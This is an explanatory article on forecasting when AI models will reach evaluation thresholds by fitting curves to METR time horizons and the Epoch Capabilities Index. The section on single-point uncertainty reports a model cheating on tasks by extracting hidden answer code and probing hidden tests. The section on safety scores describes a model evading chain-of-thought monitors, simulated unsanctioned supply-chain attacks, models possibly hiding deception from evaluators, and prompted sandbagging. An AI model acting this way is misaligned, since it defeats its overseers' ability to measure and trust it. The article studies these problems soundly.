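# Projecting when AI models will cross evaluation thresholds by fitting polynomial curves to past scores

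## What a threshold-crossing projection claims

A threshold-crossing projection estimates the date at which AI models will reach a chosen score on a test. Evaluators at AI companies and outside institutes give each new model the same tasks and record how many it completes. The results, ordered by release date, form a score series. The evaluators also set a threshold in advance, which is a score that should trigger some conclusion or action. To make the projection, a forecaster fits a curve to the past scores and extends it beyond the newest model. The crossing date is the date at which the curve reaches the threshold. It can be calculated in a spreadsheet in a few minutes, but it is harder to interpret.

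### Reading a date from seven scores

The invented scores below are the percentages of tasks that seven successive models solved on one evaluation, with a new model every half-year. Time t is measured in half-years from the middle score, and the thresholds are 60 and 80 percent.

| Time t (half-years) | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (invented, percent) | 10 | 13 | 19 | 22 | 30 | 34 | 41 |

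The scores in the table rise in nearly a straight line. They gain 31 points in six half-year steps, a little over five points per step, and no model does worse than its predecessor. The last model scored 41 percent, 19 points below the lower threshold of 60 percent. At the same pace, a model should reach 60 percent a little under two years after the last one in the table, and 80 percent about two years after that.

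The scores gained 12 points over the first three steps and 19 over the last three. A straight line that follows the recent pace instead reaches 60 percent after a year and a half and 80 percent after just over three years. The two projections use the same scores, but their crossing dates differ by about four months at the lower threshold and about eight at the upper one. Nobody can tell by eye whether the scores really curve upward or whether noise in the seven results only makes them look that way.

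Fitting a curve replaces the ruler with a rule. The curves at issue here are polynomials, which are sums of powers of t, each multiplied by a fixed number:

score(t) = a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + … + a_d t^d

The highest power, d, is the degree. A straight trend line is a polynomial of degree 1. Degree 2 gives a quadratic, which bends in one direction throughout, and degree 3 gives a cubic, which can bend one way and then the other. The data determine the numbers a₀, a₁ and so on, usually by least squares.

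Interpolation means reading the fitted curve between dates that the data cover. At t = 0.5, for instance, there are observed scores on both sides, 22 and 30, which leave a sensible curve little room for error. Extrapolation means reading the curve outside the range of the data, here before t = −3 or after t = 3. No model in the table has reached 60 percent, so both crossing dates fall outside that range, with observed scores on only one side.

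Most of the published work fits a polynomial either to a quantity itself or, when the quantity grows by multiplication, to its logarithm. A straight line fitted to the logarithm implies exponential growth, even if the line makes the growth look modest. If ln h = a + bt, then h = e^a · e^(bt), so h grows by the same factor in every equal stretch of time and doubles every (ln 2)/b.

### Time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

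Two real series recur throughout this literature. The first comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks in software and machine-learning research, from one-second steps to projects of many hours, and timed skilled people on most of them. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted, for each model, a curve for its chance of success:

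p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log m))

Here m is the time a skilled person needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The model succeeds half the time when m equals h, so h is its 50 percent time horizon. It measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon is not how long a model can work alone, and that on tasks models can do, they are usually several times faster than people.

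On this measure, GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Extending the trend naively, they projected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Growing from 110 minutes to 167 hours takes about six and a half doublings (a factor of about 91), or about 3.7 years from o3 at 207 days per doubling. They caution that the trend may change and may not carry over to real work.

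The pace has since increased. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for the plot before its November 2026 update. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with a new suite that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. METR had already warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable on the old suite.

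The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, answers a different problem. A benchmark (a fixed test on which developers compare models) separates models only while they score somewhere in its middle range, and models now pass through that range quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, therefore estimates a single score per model from many benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They suppose that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

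score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b the steepness with which scores on that benchmark rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Epoch AI compares the idea to chess, where players have Elo ratings and puzzles can have them too. Two models that never took the same test can still end up on one scale, so long as other models link their tests. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

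The zero point and units are conventions, which the published index rescales, but the shape of the series matters for forecasting. Among record-setting models, those that scored higher at release than every earlier model, capability rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale. Ho and colleagues extended the line to about 4.4 units in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. They also found that capability closely tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon. By their conversion, a gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, so linear growth in capability corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. All of this assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues call untrue but assume for simplicity.

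Most published AI forecasts fit a straight line on a transformed scale. Some use a quadratic, which lets growth speed up or slow down. Cubics and higher degrees are rare, but they are worth studying because spreadsheet programs offer them in the same menu as the straight line, and a higher-degree polynomial always fits the same data at least as closely as a lower one.

### Who asks for crossing dates

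Much of the demand for these projections comes from safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reviewed the policies of twelve developers and found capability thresholds in nine. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, that creates duties for the developer when a model reaches it. Under the OpenAI policy that METR quotes, the company needs adequate safeguards before it deploys a model at the "High" level, and while it is still developing a model at the "Critical" level.

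A duty of that kind takes time to prepare for. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for an imaginary developer, contains a sample cyberattack threshold that a model reaches if it can solve, half the time, offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before *developing* such a model, the developer must have security strong enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing it. That deadline has passed by the time an evaluation shows the score, so a developer in this position needs an advance estimate, even a poor one, of when a model will reach the threshold.

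The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explicitly requires such estimates from its signatories. The code offers developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the code's chairs write that they drafted this part for only about 5 to 15 companies. Signatories define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For each risk with such tiers, Measure 1.1 commits them to give "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimates may be time ranges or probability distributions, and may draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other companies. Signatories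 must justify the estimates, including their assumptions and uncertainties.

The measure does not require curve fitting or any other particular method. A recital in the European Commission's text comes closer to such a requirement, since signatories recognise in it that they should consider extrapolated research and development trajectories when they identify systemic risks. California's Senate Bill 53 also requires large developers to publish how they define and assess capability thresholds, but the passage METR quotes from it includes no requirement to give a date.

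### Three claims behind one date

Suppose a forecaster uses the invented scores to say that AI will cross 60 percent in a little under two years. The forecaster may mean only that the fitted curve equals 60 percent at that time. Anyone can check that claim by arithmetic, given the seven scores, the kind of curve and the rule for fitting it, and no future model's score can show it to be wrong.

Most listeners will take the projection to mean that some company will have released a model scoring at least 60 percent by then. That prediction can be wrong even if the arithmetic is right, because models arrive at intervals and each scores somewhat above or below the trend. On the slower of the two readings above, the ruler meets 60 percent at about t = 6.7, when no new model is due. A strong model at t = 6 might already pass the threshold, or a weak one at t = 7 might still miss it. A model's score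 can also be in dispute. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated its attempts to cheat.

The word "released" also matters, because developers have finished models that the public has not seen, and a series of public releases lags behind them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated the recent speed-up in its models' progress at 1.7 times, while METR, which also counted unreleased models, estimated 1.9. The EU timelines concern the date when a company will *have* a model above a tier, which can come well before release. Outsiders can rarely correct for the lag. METR had unusually deep access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

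But policymakers usually care about whether the danger that the level stands for is present. In its sample cyber threshold, METR's template describes the danger as a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own for no more than human experts would cost, then uses a score on eight-hour challenges as a substitute. A curve can at best predict when a model will reach that score. The past scores don't test the separate assumption that reaching it means the danger has arrived.

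There is evidence that benchmark scores can greatly overstate practical ability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared estimates derived from ECI and METR's horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own research work. He found 80 percent success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment of his own, and about 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap probably arises because METR's human times come from people new to the task. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same issues, but a factor of 33 is still hard to explain entirely this way. Practical ability is also improving. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent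 between March and October.

The kind of work matters too. In METR's November update, models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and, according to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Scores can also understate the danger. If evaluators fail to draw out a model's best performance, the model may be dangerous before its score reaches the threshold.

Evaluators keep scores and threshold findings apart. METR (2026) states in its summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5 that it did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Weeks later, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research seemed to have been crossed already (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). She based this on her reading of METR's Anthropic report and the company's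 policy. The report drew on training and computing data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff, and its headline figure was a rate of progress rather than a fixed score for a model to reach.

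## Assembling scores that can be compared over time

The seven invented scores were ready to fit, with one model every half-year and no uncertainty about how each was tested. To assemble a series of real scores, someone has to decide which models belong in it, check that the test and the way it was run stayed the same, and find out how far off each score could be. These decisions can move the projected crossing date by months, and readers can't detect them from the fitted curve.

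### Which models enter the series

Many new models are weaker than the best available, either because they are smaller, cheaper versions of a flagship or because their developers trail the leaders by months. A curve fitted to every release tracks something like the average model on the market, so it can flatten when many weaker models come out, even if the best models keep improving. Threshold projections usually concern the best model, because a danger exists once a single model has the ability in question. Forecasters therefore filter out the weaker models.

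Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepared each of its capability series in four ways to see whether the filter changed the conclusion. Epoch AI and METR usually keep only record-setting models, which prevents weaker models and cheap variants from lowering the curve. All seven invented models would pass this filter. But it favours lucky results. If the model at t = 1 had scored 35 by luck instead of 30, the model at t = 2, which scored 34, would have been dropped from the series even though its ability was the same. A series of records also cannot fall, even if later models are worse.

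Another option is to include only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, leaving out minor variants. Luck then has less influence on which models are included, because they are chosen by name rather than by score. A company that releases ten variants also doesn't get ten attempts at a record. However, someone still has to judge which variants are minor, and the data omits any record set by another developer.

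Epoch AI's remaining two versions turn the record-setting series into daily values. One assigns each day the best score so far, which produces a staircase and gives a quiet half-year as much weight as a busy one. If ability rises steadily and a new model comes out every six months, the staircase lags the underlying trend by three months on average. If developers then switch to a release every two months, the average lag shrinks to one month, and the staircase shows two months of apparent progress on top of the real trend. To avoid this, the other version draws a straight line from each record to the next, so the value for a day in March may depend on a model released in June. Either version would also turn the seven invented scores into more than a thousand daily values, although these would still be based on only seven tests.

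Epoch AI's main conclusions held under all four preparations. This is reassuring, but Epoch AI was asking whether progress had sped up, which is easier to answer than when a curve will reach a given level.

A forecaster who uses another organisation's measurements is also limited to the models that organisation has tested and published results for. METR warns on its tracker that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. Its staff can't test everything, tend to prioritise evaluations that feed into risk assessments, and publish only the estimates they are confident in. After the May 2026 update, the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon, but a chart of the scores doesn't show that such models are missing.

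The filter can even depend on how a company names its products. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) projected METR's 80 percent time horizon to the end of 2030. Their METR dataset held 32 models, but they fitted the line only to the ten whose names contained "gpt". This rule kept five versions from the GPT-4 generation and dropped OpenAI's o3 and every Claude model. The chart shows all 32 models, so readers have to check the supplement to learn that 22 of them had no influence on the line. Readers can tell that the filter made little difference only because the paper also reports a fit to all 32 models, which implies a doubling time of 6.8 months, compared with about 7 months for the ten.

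In the same paper, O'Neill and colleagues also selected among whole series, which is less visible. For a chart of doubling times across the AI industry, they started with 298 series and kept the 158 that were growing, had a fairly narrow interval for the doubling time, and fitted an exponential curve reasonably well (the curve had to account for at least half of the variation). They then chose 12 of these for the chart. A series that had stalled or declined could not have appeared, so the chart is weak evidence about whether AI measures in general grow exponentially.

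### Whether the test stayed the same

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones and ended up auditing the data instead. The audit is a single-author preprint that covers public records up to 12 August 2026. Slightly simplified, its equation for what a score depends on is

Y = h_{b,v}(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Y is the score and θ is the model's underlying ability. The function h turns ability into a score and is specific to version v of benchmark b. The score also depends on p, the prompts and software around the model; r, the computing budget the model may use while it works; and j, the judge or scoring rule. ε is added noise. Costa uses the equation as a checklist and doesn't estimate it. A trend in Y reflects a trend in θ only if everything else stayed the same or the forecaster corrected for what changed.

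METR's series is a good case to study because METR documented what changed. In January 2026, METR replaced version 1.0 of its time-horizon suite with version 1.1 (METR, 2026). It revised 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of those. METR also switched to different software for running the tests. It then remeasured 14 of its 33 earlier models. Some of the rest were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the software, and some had never been near the frontier. The table gives the 50 percent time horizons of six models, in minutes, as METR published them that month.

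| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

On the new suite, the older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, so the trend became steeper. GPT-5 came out about 29 months after the first GPT-4. Between the two, the horizon doubled 4.7 times on the old suite, or once every 6.2 months, and 5.9 times on the new one, or once every 4.9 months. For the whole series since 2023, METR's doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days, although the sets of models behind the two figures differ somewhat.

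To join two versions of a test, Costa takes the models that sat both and fits a line to their results:

g(Y_new) = α + β · g(Y_old) + ε

Here g is the scale, in this case the base-2 logarithm. If β equals 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor, and a forecaster can correct for the switch with that one number. For seven models with results on both METR versions, Costa finds a β of 1.206, with a 95 percent interval of 1.021 to 1.390, so one doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A doubling time of 165 days would become about 137 days, which covers most of the drop to the 131 days that METR reported.

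Seven models are a small sample for this estimate. When Costa leaves out one model at a time, β ranges from 1.126 to 1.275. A departure from 1 as large as the one observed would be statistically significant in only about 63 percent of such comparisons, and reliably detecting a 10 percent departure would take around 31 shared models. The method also treats the old results as exact, though Costa acknowledges that they are not. The estimate can also depend on the scale. In a comparison between MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, β is 0.976 on the logit scale, which stretches the two ends of the percentage range, and 1.312 in plain percentages.

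It is safest to use one version of a test throughout, but this isn't always possible because developers retire old models. METR had to combine old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new results for later models, and the doubling time over the full period since 2019 stayed at 196 days. So the change of suite barely affects a long trend, but it greatly affects the pace measured over the last two or three years, which many forecasters extend.

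The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids depending on any single test, but the raw scores need a good deal of preparation. Epoch AI now draws on 59 benchmarks and reports values for 264 models. It takes each model's highest score across settings and drops models with fewer than four scores. It also corrects for lucky guesses and for faulty questions, which amounts to

corrected score = (raw score − guessing score) / (highest possible score − guessing score)

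In the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, a set of hard mathematics problems, 43 percent of the problems contained errors. The highest possible score was therefore 57 percent, so a raw score of 40 percent would be rescaled to about 70 percent. If a model has scores on both the faulty and corrected versions, only the score on the corrected version counts.

METR's time horizons are among the index's 59 inputs, so agreement between the index and the METR series is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two separate sources would be. Costa's audit suggests that such overlap is common. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 programme produced 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative events, which are mostly benchmark results. By a standard measure of concentration, the whole record is equivalent to 1.85 equally large sources. Costa selected the 62 systems in the sample, so these shares may not hold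 for the field as a whole. Still, if METR's tasks share a flaw, all 52 measurements share it too, and a curve that fits them closely would not correct for it.

Results on an unchanged test still depend on how hard evaluators try to get the model to perform well, an effort they call elicitation. METR says it first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and keeps it working step by step), and fixes faults that have nothing to do with ability. After the main run, it checks whether the model was allowed enough text to work with. Software alone can change the result. On the same set of older tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with METR's previous software and 6.0 minutes with its new software. METR suspects that the earlier scaffold got slightly better performance out of the model.

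Scaffolds have made a larger difference elsewhere. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, found that the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, by almost 40 percent in late 2024, compared with the best model in a basic scaffold. The gap has since shown signs of closing. If a series starts with basic scaffolds and ends with elaborate ones, its trend reflects improvements in both the scaffolds and the models.

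Suppose the evaluators in the invented series gave the last three models better tools, which raised each model's score by 4 points. The models themselves then account for 27 of the 31 points gained over six steps, or 4.5 points per step instead of 5.2. If later models get the same tools and no further help, the straight-line projection reaches 60 percent about three months later than it did before this correction, and 80 percent almost seven months later.

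A fixed setup would avoid the problem, but it may understate the abilities of new models if they work best with other tools. For a threshold meant to indicate danger, the best available setup is more relevant because a determined attacker would use it. The forecaster then needs to know when the setup changed and, ideally, to have scores for a few models under both the old and new setups.

### How far a single point can be off

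METR estimates the uncertainty of a time horizon by resampling. A program draws at random, with repeats, from about 80 families of similar tasks, then from the tasks within each family and the model's attempts at each task, and recalculates the horizon. After many rounds, the spread of the results shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite. METR reported in a March 2026 note that, with only about 230 tasks, the interval often extends by a factor of 2 in both directions. At a doubling time of four months, a factor of 2 equals four months of progress.

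A main contributor to the time-horizon paper has asked readers, in a post for METR, to take these intervals literally. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the contributor had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because all models face the same tasks and their errors are partly correlated. The estimates also depend on how METR averages people's completion times. Using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would make the average times about 25 percent longer. If that lengthened every model's horizon equally, the growth rate would stay the same, but the series would reach a threshold set in hours about a third of a doubling time earlier.

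Errors that affect only the newest models are more serious, because they bend the curve just where the extrapolation starts. The March note gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR put at 11 hours 59 minutes. Roughly 15 percent of METR's tasks are public, and without them the figure fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Removing those tasks changed the result for most other models by only 5 to 10 percent. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's author thinks the scores are probably legitimate. The drop still amounts to about three quarters of a doubling, or three months of progress at the recent pace.

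The same note reports that replacing Opus 4.6's record on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a perfect one lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9. This happens because METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's successes. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve slope more gently, so it reaches the 50 percent mark at longer task lengths, where there is little data to constrain it. Other reasonable curves lower the horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent.

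Task lengths are also uncertain. When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, METR estimates its length, and about 80 percent of these estimates are within a factor of 4 of the true length. The longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than METR assumes, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, though anything from 0 to 60 percent is possible. In the same month, METR also fixed a mistake in its fitting method, which reduced recent horizons by up to 20 percent and earlier ones by less.

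Most of these changes lower the latest points and leave the older ones roughly where they were. Some of the apparent speed-up in the old suite's results could therefore be an artefact of its shortage of long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder. The much longer tasks in METR's suite of November 2026 should reduce this shortage.

No amount of extra tasks would have settled the case of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI gave to METR for testing in June 2026. On METR's standard scaffold, the model cheated more often than any public model before it. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

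| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The standard rule makes the model look weaker than it is if it could have solved some of these tasks honestly. Counting the attempts as successes rewards it for finding bugs in the test. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level, though it seems fairer. The highest of the three figures is about 24 times the lowest. That is four and a half doublings, or a year and a half at a doubling time of four months. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement, and believes that prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

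METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to judge a model, but a forecaster who adds 11.3 hours to the series because it lies near the trend cannot then count that point as evidence that the trend continued.

### Scores for safety behaviour

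The scores discussed so far are ones that developers want to raise. Evaluators also measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, how well its safeguards resist jailbreaks (tricks for getting around them), how often it deceives, and whether it notices that it is being tested. These scores can improve in one release and get worse in the next, and Costa notes that they need not rise or fall steadily with general capability. Keeping only record-setting models would be a mistake here because it would remove every result that was worse than an earlier one.

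It helps to look at what a test measures rather than the heading it appears under. AISI reports its self-replication tests among the risks of losing control over AI, but they measure a capability, which is whether a model could copy itself to other computers. Success rates on them rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, as a capability score would be expected to.

Resistance to jailbreaks, by contrast, depends heavily on what the developer chooses to defend. The best-known figure comes from AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI's experts searched for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in two models released six months apart. The later model took about 40 times as much effort. The UK government described this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

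A line fits any two points exactly, so there is no residual to show whether it describes the trend well. If the growth is exponential, a 40-fold rise in six months means the effort doubles about every 34 days. At that rate, the effort would grow another 1,600-fold over the next year, and a jailbreak that took five hours would take 8,000, or about four years of full-time work. Nobody at AISI claims this, and the trends report states that it "should not be read as a forecast".

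The two models also don't represent the whole field. The test covered biological misuse, which AISI calls one of the most heavily defended domains, and AISI found that protection varies hugely with the provider and the type of request. A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, says that different providers' latest models might take anywhere from 30 minutes to five hours to break. A series that switches from one company's model to another's could therefore show a large rise or fall even if neither company had changed its protections.

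Developers can also change the safeguards without changing the underlying model. For the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final version and one it calls "railfree". Anyone assembling a series of safety scores has to record which kind of version produced each score, and use the same kind throughout.

In OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, some safety measures improved while others got worse. OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and substantially more resistant to jailbreaks, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's safety overview adds that Astra is less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions. But Astra also became better at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI monitors, and could in some cases evade the monitors when instructed to. In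 September 2026, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models had. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust.) OpenAI's finding about restrictions in general and AISI's finding about one kind of simulated attack can both be true, so a forecaster with only one of the two series would misjudge the other.

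Training makes these scores even harder to interpret. If a new model scores lower for deception than its predecessor on the same test, it may deceive less, or it may have learned not to deceive where evaluators can see it. METR considered this problem after testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which misbehaved fairly openly. METR found this openness somewhat reassuring, because a developer that catches open misbehaviour would probably catch worse tendencies too. It writes that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR also saw the model reason substantially about the test environment. AISI's trends report adds that models can sometimes underperform on purpose when prompted to, although AISI had no evidence at the time that they did so unprompted.

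Measuring test awareness directly may not give a reliable way to correct the other scores. OpenAI tracks what it calls verbalized metagaming, in which a model reasons in its chain of thought about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Because the measure captures only what the model writes down, the count could fall for a model like Astra, which controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, even if the model thinks about its graders as much as before. OpenAI later revised its description to stress that it measures only verbalized metagaming, and removed a plot comparing metrics to reduce confusion.

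These published results mostly compare a model with one predecessor, or with earlier models as a group. To fit a trend, evaluators would have to run one unchanged set of attacks or scenarios on at least three successive models from the same developer, and preferably many more, with the safeguards in a known state each time. Even then, the curve would largely reflect how much effort the developer had put into that problem, which the developer can change with the next release.

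## Fitting a polynomial by least squares

Least squares is the standard rule for choosing a curve to represent a series of scores. Among all polynomials of a given degree, it picks the one with the smallest sum of squared gaps between the curve and the scores. Applying it to the seven invented scores gives an estimate of how much progress accelerated and a range for that estimate.

### The equations and their solution

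The fit starts by writing each score as a polynomial in time plus an error:

yᵢ = a₀ + a₁tᵢ + a₂tᵢ² + … + a_d tᵢ^d + εᵢ

Here yᵢ is the score of model i, tᵢ is its release date and εᵢ is everything the polynomial leaves out, such as luck on the test or a model that is unusually good for its date. Nobody can observe εᵢ directly. For any trial set of coefficients, though, a forecaster can calculate the residuals, which are the differences between the observed scores and the curve. Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise

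S = Σ (yᵢ − a₀ − a₁tᵢ − … − a_d tᵢ^d)²

Squaring stops positive and negative residuals from cancelling, and it makes one residual of 4 points count as much as sixteen residuals of 1 point. It also makes the minimum easy to find. Even when the fitted curve bends, S is a quadratic function of the coefficients, with a single lowest point where its derivative with respect to every coefficient is zero.

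In matrix form, the n equations become y = Xa + ε. The column y holds the n scores, a holds the d + 1 coefficients and ε holds the errors. X is a table with one row per model, and row i contains 1, tᵢ, tᵢ² and so on up to tᵢ^d. Setting the derivatives of S to zero gives

XᵀX â = Xᵀy, and therefore â = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged, the exponent −1 denotes the inverse matrix, and the hat marks an estimate. The solution is unique as long as the series has at least d + 1 different dates.

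For a quadratic through the invented scores, the calculation fits on the back of an envelope. The seven scores add up to 169. Multiplying each score by its t before adding gives 146, and multiplying by t² gives 696. The squares of the seven dates add up to 28 and their fourth powers to 196, while the odd powers cancel. The matrix equation then reads

7a₀ + 28a₂ = 169
28a₁ = 146
28a₀ + 196a₂ = 696

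The middle line gives a₁ = 146/28 = 5.21. Subtracting 4 times the top line from the bottom line leaves 84a₂ = 20, so a₂ = 0.238. The top line then gives a₀ = 23.19. The same method produces the other fits in the table.

| Degree | Curve fitted to the invented scores | Sum of squared residuals | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.14 + 5.21t | 9.57 | 0.988 |
| 2 | 23.19 + 5.21t + 0.238t² | 4.81 | 0.994 |
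| 3 | 23.19 + 5.41t + 0.238t² − 0.0278t³ | 4.64 | 0.994 |
| 4 | 23.39 + 5.41t + 0.057t² − 0.0278t³ + 0.0189t⁴ | 4.48 | 0.994 |

R² is the share of the variation in the scores that the curve accounts for. It equals 1 − S/Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)², where ȳ is the average score and the denominator is 770.9 for these data. Almost any curve that rises steadily will get a high R² on scores that rise steadily, so an R² of 0.988 is weak evidence that the trend is a straight line. Adding a power to the polynomial never lowers R², so tests for choosing the degree have to correct for that.

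Real series are often much more scattered. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits straight lines to benchmark scores against release date. The date accounted for 47 percent of the variation on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 72 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The growth rate can be very uncertain even when R² is fairly high. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates time horizons for models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. Its trend has an R² of 0.84 and a doubling time of 373 days, with a 95 percent interval of 167 to 691 days.

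### Why time starts in the middle

Suppose the seven invented models came out every half-year from 2023.0 to 2026.0, and a forecaster fits the quadratic to the calendar year x instead of t. The result is

score = 3,882,339.36 − 3,845.76x + 0.95238x²

This is the same curve as before, but the constant is now the curve's value in the year 0, about two thousand years before the first score. The three terms are in the millions and must cancel almost exactly to leave a score between 10 and 41. If someone copies the last coefficient as 0.952, every fitted score falls by more than 1,500 points.

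This happens because x and x² are almost collinear over such a short period, meaning that each is nearly a straight-line function of the other. Their correlation across these seven dates is 0.99999998. Changes in the other coefficients can therefore offset a large change in one almost perfectly. If the last score had been 42 instead of 41, the constant would have risen by about 975,000, but no fitted score would have moved by more than 0.76 points. With time centred, or counted from the average date, the same change moves the level from 23.19 to 23.10 and the speed from 5.21 to 5.32. The coefficient of the squared term rises by a quarter in both versions because the higher last score makes the series more curved.

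In exact arithmetic, centring changes only the coefficients. GraphPad, a statistics software company, explains that the centred model gives the same curve and sum of squares unless the uncentred calculation ran into arithmetic errors. Computers round the numbers they store, so such errors do happen, especially at higher degrees. The fitting function in NumPy, a Python numerical library, warns users when a fit is badly conditioned, meaning that rounding can noticeably change the answer. Its manual suggests lowering the degree or subtracting the mean from the dates. *Troubleshooting*, a manual page hosted by Debian, recommends also dividing by the standard deviation, which keeps the high powers from growing very large.

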